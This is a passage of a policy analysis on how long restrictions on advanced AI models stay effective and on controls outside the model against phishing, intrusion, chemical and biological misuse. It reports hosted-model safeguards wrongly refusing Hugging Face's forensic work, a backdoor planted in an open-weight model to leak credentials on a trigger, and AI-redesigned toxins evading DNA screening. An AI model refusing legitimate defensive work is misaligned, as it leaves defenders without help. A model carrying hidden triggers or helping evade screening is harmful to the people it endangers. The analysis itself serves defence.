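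| Model | Restriction | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Full weights withheld | Nearly 9 months, until OpenAI published them |
| LLaMA | Weights for approved researchers only | About a week, until somebody leaked them |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Selected organisations only | Still in force in November, but Fable 5 went on sale after 9 weeks |
| Claude Fable 5 | No access for anyone | 19 days, until the government lifted its controls |

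A restriction stops hindering attackers once a good enough substitute appears, whatever the developer does. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates that open-weight models are about four months behind the best closed ones on general tests. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reported in August that AISI estimates a gap of four to seven months on hacking tasks.

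Counting from April, AISI's range implies that open-weight models would match Mythos Preview between August and November. Kimi K3 was not far behind it on the 32-step attack in July. GPT-5.5, a hosted model, completed the attack within weeks of Mythos Preview, so anyone who could get past its safeguards had little need to wait for an open-weight model. Anthropic predicted in June that many other companies would have models of this class within six to 12 months.

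Four months is a short time to repair software. By convention, whoever finds a flaw gives the maker 90 days to fix it before publishing it. If the maker uses all 90, a four-month lag leaves users about one month to install the patch, and a seven-month lag leaves them about four. This applies only to flaws reported on the first day of the lag.

The lag might also be longer for a model that nobody can buy, because other developers can't train their own models on its answers. AISI and Epoch measured the lag when most leading models were on sale. How much difference this makes is unknown.

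### Why the lag does not carry over to biology

Epoch's figure averages tests of general ability, and an open-weight model can keep up in mathematics and programming but fall behind in virology, for example because its developer removed material on pathogens from the training data. AISI's figure comes from attacks that a model can carry out from start to finish on a practice network. Biology has no equivalent test, so nobody can say when an open-weight model gives the same practical help as a closed one did months earlier.

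The available tests suggest a shorter lag: June's GLM-5.2 roughly matched April's GPT-5.5 on written virology questions. But these scores are poor predictors of success in the lab, so the lag could be close to zero for knowledge and much longer for the practical help that a would-be attacker needs most.

A delay of a few months also helps defenders less in biology than in cybersecurity, because a new vaccine normally takes far longer to develop than a software patch. Biological attacks are rare, too. With two attempts a year, as in the invented pathogen example, a four-month delay would cover less than one attempt on average.

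### Defenders without access

Restrictions can hinder defenders during an attack, as Hugging Face found in July 2026. Its staff were trying to work out what the attackers' code did after a break-in. According to CBS News, the safeguards on advanced hosted models, including Claude Opus and Fable, misclassified this work as an attempt to build an exploit. The staff switched to GLM-5.2 because it would help with exploits.

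Hugging Face therefore benefited from a Chinese company's decision to publish its weights, and counts of misuse leave that benefit out. The refusals certainly cost Hugging Face time, but nobody appears to have published how many hours, so the loss is hard to weigh against any attacks that the same safeguards prevented.

Arranging vetted access beforehand would probably have helped, and in May Anthropic already had a scheme that let security professionals work without some of the safeguards. But few companies know in advance that they will need such access. Anthropic wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced tools. About 200 organisations, at most one in a thousand of that number, then had Mythos Preview or an invitation to use it.

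### What developers check before they publish weights

Developers who publish a model's weights cannot undo the release, but they seldom do testing suited to an irreversible decision. Paskov and colleagues at RAND reviewed 37 model families, and only one fully met their standard. If the other 36 caused no known disaster, their developers may have judged the risk correctly or been lucky, and in most cases nobody collected the evidence needed to tell which.

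One developer's caution also achieves little if its rivals do not share it. OpenAI delayed its gpt-oss models in July 2025 for further safety testing. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel point out in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability within weeks of the gpt-oss release, without presenting comparable tests. They want shared standards that grow stricter as models become more capable, and suggest that developers might eventually give some weights only to verified users. Those weights could still leak, as LLaMA's did after Meta limited access to approved researchers.

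Tse and colleagues argue that an open-weight model should trigger concern at a lower level of ability than a hosted one, because a host's safeguards can reduce the risk. Their argument is somewhat more credible because Z.AI, which helped write it, would have to follow the stricter rule itself.

### Government action

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI and security. CyberScoop says the order put in writing a voluntary arrangement under which developers let officials test new models for national security risks. It also set up a clearinghouse for government agencies to handle information about software flaws. Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to place mandatory restrictions on Fable 5. At the government's request, OpenAI then limited its next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to partners the administration had approved.

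Christopher Padilla, who ran export controls in the George W. Bush administration, wrote on LinkedIn that this showed "the risks of ad hoc, transactional policymaking". Anthropic accepts that a government should be able to block an unsafe release, but wants a law that sets out a clear and transparent process. Such a law would also produce better evidence, because officials would have to state what they feared and what they had found. Anthropic says the letter of 12 June contained no details of either.

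In July, some US officials were considering a ban on Chinese open-weight models. Had it been in force, Hugging Face, an American company, could not lawfully have used GLM-5.2. A ban might still serve purposes other than preventing misuse, such as keeping hidden faults out of American systems.

China has moved toward restricting the supply of AI. In a July speech, President Xi Jinping urged developers to "encourage open-source" but also warned about the technology's pace, according to The Wire China. In October the Ministry of Commerce proposed an export ban on AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure or government networks, or threaten military targets. Language models that officials consider "world-leading" could also face limits on their use abroad.

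Ding and Anderson described in Bloomberg in November how Chinese developers have responded. Tencent reduced the hacking abilities of its Hy4 model before release, and Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba released its latest Qwen model without the weights. It may also have had commercial reasons, since a company can charge for a hosted model more easily than for one people can download.

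These changes could affect how long a restriction is effective more than anything American developers do. The open-weight models that came closest to the leading ones on AISI's tests were all Chinese. If their developers publish weaker versions or stop publishing, attackers will have to wait longer for a substitute, and withholding an American model will prevent more harm. The lag of four to seven months is from the period before these changes.

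It is uncertain how much weaker the new models are at hacking, because these companies still want to sell models that program well. Xiaojian Li, the founder of the Chinese safety company Fangcun AI, told Bloomberg that removing offensive material from training is a good compromise between cost and effectiveness but does not eliminate the risk.

The Chinese proposal also has limits as a safety measure. Charles Li of TeamT5 thinks Beijing increasingly sees these abilities as strategic assets, and an export ban would leave China's own state hackers free to use them. According to Bloomberg, the draft mentions attacks on infrastructure, networks and military targets but not pathogens. The ban also could not recall Kimi K3 or GLM-5.2, which people around the world have already downloaded.

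## Controls that act outside the model

Once people have downloaded a model, protection against its misuse has to come from outside the model. Mail providers, banks, network owners, DNA suppliers, chemical sellers and the companies that run models for others could provide it. The evidence that their controls work is much better for some threats than for others, and a good deal of it predates capable AI.

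### Phishing

A mail provider can check whether a message came from the domain in its address (the part after the @ sign). In February 2024 Google began requiring bulk senders to sign their mail so that Gmail could make this check, and it reported that unauthenticated messages fell by 65% that year. The drop shows that senders complied, but fraud may not have fallen with it. A fraudster who can't use a bank's own address can still register a domain that looks like the bank's and sign his mail correctly.

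The evidence for better login methods is stronger. A security key or passkey is a secret stored on a person's device, and the device will use it only at the genuine website's address, so the person cannot give it away by typing it into a fake login page. In 2019 Google and two universities studied attempts to take over accounts. They found that codes sent by text message stopped 96% of bulk phishing and 76% of targeted attacks, and that nobody who relied only on security keys lost an account to phishing. Security keys and passkeys work even when a phishing email fools the reader, so better-written emails do not weaken their protection.

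Security keys do have gaps. Many websites still accept a password if the key is missing, and malware can steal a session after the owner has logged in. Keys also can't help victims who send the money themselves, as in romance scams.

The last chance to stop those scams is at the payment, when a bank can compare the recipient's name with the account or delay an unusual transfer. Since October 2024 British banks have had to reimburse most people tricked into making a bank transfer, up to £85,000. The sending and receiving banks split the cost, so both have a reason to look for fraud. UK Finance, the banks' trade body, counted about 20% fewer of these scams in 2024, but losses fell by only 2%, which suggests that the larger frauds were harder to stop. Most of that year came before the reimbursement rule, so the figures are weak evidence of its effect.

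### Intrusion and worms

A patch protects a computer only if its owner installs it before an attacker exploits the flaw. Verizon's 2024 review of data breaches found that, after a patch was released, organisations took about 55 days to fix half of the flaws on a US government list of those that attackers were exploiting. Attackers typically began scanning for such flaws within five days of their publication.

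As a rough illustration, suppose a company patches a flaw on day 55 and attackers begin on day five, leaving it exposed for 50 days. If AI lets attackers begin on day one, exposure rises to 54 days, or 8% more. For a careful company that patches on day 15, exposure rises from ten days to 14, or 40% more. Faster attackers therefore reduce the relative benefit of patching quickly, though the slow company remains in far more danger. The slow company would gain more from halving its patching time than from restrictions that kept the better model from attackers.

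WannaCry spread in May 2017 through a flaw that Microsoft had patched 59 days earlier. NotPetya, a month later, was harder to stop because it also used stolen passwords, which let it move from an unpatched machine to patched ones nearby. Network separation, which limits the machines that can reach one another, helps contain this kind of spread. The shipping company Maersk rebuilt its network after NotPetya from a server in Ghana that survived because a power cut had taken it offline. The laboratory worm that Guan and colleagues built did not have to get past network separation.

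Separation is also the main protection for hospital scanners and factory equipment that owners can't easily patch. But it is expensive and inconvenient, and a forgotten connection can defeat it.

Detection may be the weakest of these defences against fast AI agents. Mandiant reported that intruders in the cases it investigated in 2024 went unnoticed for a median of 11 days, while GPT-6.2 Astra's median run through AISI's hardened network took 15.4 hours. Agents that generate a lot of unusual activity should be easier to notice, but that helps only if somebody responds to the alarm the same day. Large companies can pay for that, but small ones mostly have to buy it as a service or rely on software that blocks suspicious activity automatically.

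### Chemicals

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons and requires its 193 member states to apply the ban to everyone on their territory. It lists toxic chemicals and precursors (the ingredients for making them) in three schedules, according to the danger they pose and how widely industry uses them. Companies that handle more than a set amount of a listed chemical must declare it and may have to admit international inspectors. Many governments also require licences to export precursors, using lists they agree on in the Australia Group, an informal body.

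In July 2023 inspectors confirmed that members of the Chemical Weapons Convention had destroyed all the stockpiles they had declared, more than 70,000 tonnes. This is strong evidence that the convention works for states that cooperate, but Syria used sarin and chlorine after it joined.

There is less evidence about small groups. Aum Shinrikyo bought its ingredients through front companies before the convention took effect, so its success does not show whether today's rules would work. The treaty's reporting thresholds suit industrial production, but a terrorist needs much smaller amounts. Stopping small purchases therefore depends largely on national law and on sellers noticing unusual orders. In July 2023, the US Congress let a programme regulating security at high-risk chemical plants expire.

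Chemicals are easier to police than code or model weights, which can spread to a million computers without anyone shipping anything. Somebody has to make, sell, ship and store a chemical ingredient, and at each stage another person can ask questions or keep a record. An attacker also has to obtain enough of the ingredient to make a weapon.

The convention covers any toxic chemical that someone intends as a weapon, including one newly designed by a computer. But sellers and customs officers work from lists, which change slowly. Member states took about 20 months after the 2018 poisoning in Salisbury, England, to agree to add the Novichok nerve agents to the convention's lists. The drug-design software in the 2022 experiment generated its candidates in under six hours. The delay in updating the lists would matter if an attacker could make a new agent from uncontrolled ingredients, which remains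 far harder than designing one.

### Who has to screen DNA orders

Laboratories order synthetic DNA by sending a supplier the sequence as a text file. In synthesis screening, software compares the order with sequences from dangerous organisms and toxins, and a person reviews anything it flags. The supplier may also check who the customer is and why they want the DNA.

The US government published its first guidance on DNA screening in 2010, and screening was voluntary. According to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026), a later order made screening a condition of research funding, and another order in mid-2025 left its future uncertain. On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a new policy. It requires recipients of federal life-science money to buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers, according to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers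 federal grantees. What about everyone else?* by NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats.

To be certified, a supplier must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of a genetic sequence). Suppliers checked 200 nucleotides at a time under the 2024 rules, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. Certified suppliers must now also verify customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The policy also covers benchtop synthesizers, machines that make DNA in the buyer's laboratory. New synthesizers will have to block any job that an approved screening program has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding and be ineligible for it for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution.

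The rules do not take full effect until October 2027, and they do not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. A supplier that sells to both covered and private buyers may decide to screen everybody, but one that sells only to private buyers has little reason to pay for screening. A bill from Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar would require screening by every supplier that sells to US customers, according to AEI's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*. In June, life scientists, technologists and former White House officials asked for mandatory screening in GEN's *Open Letter* (2026).

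The policy also applies only within the United States. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) describes similar efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand, and suggests that foreign suppliers may adopt screening to keep their American customers. That seems plausible for large exporters, but less so for small firms that sell only in their own countries.

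*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of a report in *Science*, quotes biologists who welcomed the policy but saw further gaps in it. Kevin Esvelt of MIT worries that buyers could split purchases among suppliers so that no supplier sees the full order. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins points out that the policy doesn't require anyone to replace benchtop machines already in use, and that people can alter DNA without ordering it. Drew Endy of Stanford doubts that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which must write the standards and test the software, will get enough money to do so.

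Some people may not need synthetic DNA. In 2023 officials found an unlicensed laboratory in Reedley, California, with thousands of vials of biological material. *Uncensorable, Unmonitorable, Uncontrollable*, a newsletter post by thecounterfactual, reports that officials had known of possible links to a connected site in Las Vegas since 2023, but police raided it only in January 2026, after a separate tip. Owning samples is far from having a weapon, but checking DNA orders would not have exposed either site.

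### Whether screening works

A team at Microsoft got past biosecurity screening and then helped to fix it (The Washington Times, 2025). In the study, published in *Science* in October 2025, the researchers used AI protein-design software to produce more than 70,000 altered versions of 72 toxins and other harmful proteins, then ran the corresponding DNA sequences through four screening programs. The programs detected the natural proteins well, but their results on the redesigned ones varied widely, and one program missed most of them. After software updates, the programs caught an average of about 97% of the versions that seemed most likely to work.

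This is good evidence that suppliers can fix screening software once someone finds a weakness. The team told the software's makers before publishing, much as security researchers do. But the researchers did not make the proteins, so they relied on computer predictions to judge which were "most likely to work". The study also covered single proteins rather than whole viruses, so it is more relevant to toxins than to pandemics.

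A 3% failure rate is less alarming than it may sound. An attacker who ordered ten independent designs would have about a 26% chance of getting at least one through, but the supplier would almost certainly flag others, which helps only if someone follows up on the flags. The attacker also would not know whether a design that got through worked.

Software is only part of the process. In a separate test reported in 2024, Esvelt and colleagues got the FBI's approval to order pieces of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 sent them. Under the new policy, NIST is supposed to run its own tests of suppliers and their software, which should show whether certification makes suppliers less likely to fill such orders.

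AI may also make screening easier to evade. Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026) warn in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* that AI agents may leave many current screening methods inadequate without further updates, and say that checking gene-length sequences is no longer enough by itself. They wrote it for Sentinel Bio, a bioscience funder that has long championed screening. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* says that fixed lists would miss a truly new organism, but that designing one is well beyond today's AI.

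Sentinel Bio wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen by 2030. If exactly 80% did, an attacker who picked a supplier at random would have a one in five chance of finding one that didn't, but an attacker who knew which suppliers didn't screen could always choose one of them. Monrad and colleagues therefore also want policies and disclosures to keep attackers uncertain about which suppliers screen. This secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to judge how well screening works, and a screening law that covered all suppliers would make it less necessary.

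The cost of screening appears modest. *Competitive Compliance* (2026), published by ARI, an advocacy group that supports mandatory screening, cites a British estimate of £3.50 in security benefits for every £1 spent. Any such figure depends on how likely an attack is, and forecasters' estimates of that differ by a factor of hundreds. Free screening software has at least made the cost lower and more certain.

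### Hosts, repositories and harnesses

Other controls act between a finished model and its user. *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, finds that most documented criminal use so far has involved closed models, although those cases are easier to find because the companies hosting the models search for them. A legal duty on hosts to check customers, keep logs and act on abuse would reach criminals who use closed models, and it could also cover companies that run someone else's open-weight model.

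Such a duty works only where a government can enforce it. An American or British law might have little effect on DeepSeek's hosted service, for example. Investigators can ask a company for records of a suspect's use of its hosted model, but if he downloaded the model, they must find his computer. RUSI wants Britain to clarify how its investigatory powers apply to open-weight models before serious criminals routinely use such models.

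Cloud companies could also question customers who place large orders for GPUs. Someone who wants to run Kimi K3 will probably have to place such an order. This check would miss small models like those in the German phishing trial, which don't need rented hardware.

Sites that share models can remove versions advertised as having no refusals, which would inconvenience casual users. They can also scan files, but the security company F5 Labs warns against treating such scans as a guarantee, Help Net Security reports. Microsoft and NVIDIA recommend digital signatures, which let a company confirm that it has the developer's original file. This helps guard against tampering such as the backdoor that ProjectDiscovery researchers hid in an open-weight model, which made it disclose project credentials in response to a certain trigger. Signatures protect the company that runs the model, but an attacker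 who wants an altered version will ignore a missing signature.

Harness developers could require proof of permission before their software attacks a target. ARTEX's developer did not, and users could have deleted such a check from their own copies anyway. A harness sold as a service is easier to control.

*Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) finds significant gaps in the European Union's AI Act and its code of practice for general-purpose models.

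### RAND's four layers

In August 2026 RAND proposed combining controls against a large biological attack. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) describes nine measures, which Steph Guerra grouped into four layers in an interview with RAND:

- **Information:** stronger model safeguards, vetted access to models, and limits on the most dangerous biological data and design tools.
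- **Materials:** screening of synthetic DNA and RNA orders, so that attackers can't obtain what they need.
- **Detection:** monitoring that finds signs of misuse early.
- **Response:** a fast reaction to an attack and a reliable way to trace who was behind it.

Model safeguards are therefore one part of one layer. RAND would also restrict some data that any scientist can now download, which could slow research. To address this, Guerra proposes tiered access, as already exists for human genome data, which would reserve the most sensitive material for legitimate scientists.

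If information controls, material controls and detection each independently stopped 70% of attempts (an invented figure), 2.7% of attempts would get through. Without information controls, 9% would. A layer that looks weak alone can therefore still be worth having, because it stops most of the attempts that the others would miss.

Real layers are less independent. A skilled team is more likely to get past all of them, and a model that helps someone evade DNA screening weakens the materials layer as well as the information layer. Layers can also support each other. *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development and Use* (2026) recommends checking the records kept by design software before anyone synthesises the DNA, which would give a supplier evidence beyond the sequence.

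Guerra thinks early detection and attribution might deter a state that model safeguards would not stop. The Belfer Center's *Deterrence by Resilience* takes a similar approach. A government may well abandon an attack if it expects limited success and certain exposure. A group that wants the end of the world, or doesn't expect to survive, has less reason to care about those risks. Vaccines and prepared hospitals would still reduce deaths from its attack, and would also help in a natural pandemic.

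Detection of physical material especially needs work. Homeland Security Newswire's *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology* reports that US border agents can seize suspicious biological samples but have no standard protocols for identifying them.

### The controls compared

| Threat | Main controls | Coverage | Speed | Who pays | Evidence of effect | If every attacker has the model |
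|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | Security keys, signed mail, payment checks | Wide but uneven | Seconds; setup takes longer | Websites, employers, banks | Strong for keys, mixed for payments | Keys still work; scams by conversation remain hard to stop |
| Intrusion and worms | Patches, detection, separated networks | Good in large firms, poor in old equipment | Hours to months | Software makers and network owners | Strong for patches, little against the newest agents | Works where defenders act first |
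| Pathogens | DNA screening, monitoring, vaccines | Partial; US funding rule in full force from October 2027 | Screening before delivery; vaccines take months or more | Suppliers, laboratories, taxpayers | Software tests, but no measured effect on attacks | Screening still works if updates keep up; other routes stay open |
| Chemicals | Precursor controls, treaty inspections | Nearly all states, mostly for listed chemicals | Before delivery; lists change slowly | Industry and governments | Good for declared stockpiles, thin for small groups | Mostly, because attackers still need ingredients |

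Coverage is the easiest of these to improve, but the people who pay for it often gain little from it. NTI notes that responsible DNA suppliers have had to compete with firms that skip safeguards. A small hospital that divides up its network also protects its neighbours from a worm, but it pays the full cost. Developers who publish model weights pay none of these costs by default. A government that relies on such controls instead of restricting models would have to require them by law or help pay for them, especially where an attack would hurt many people besides those who saved money by skipping them.
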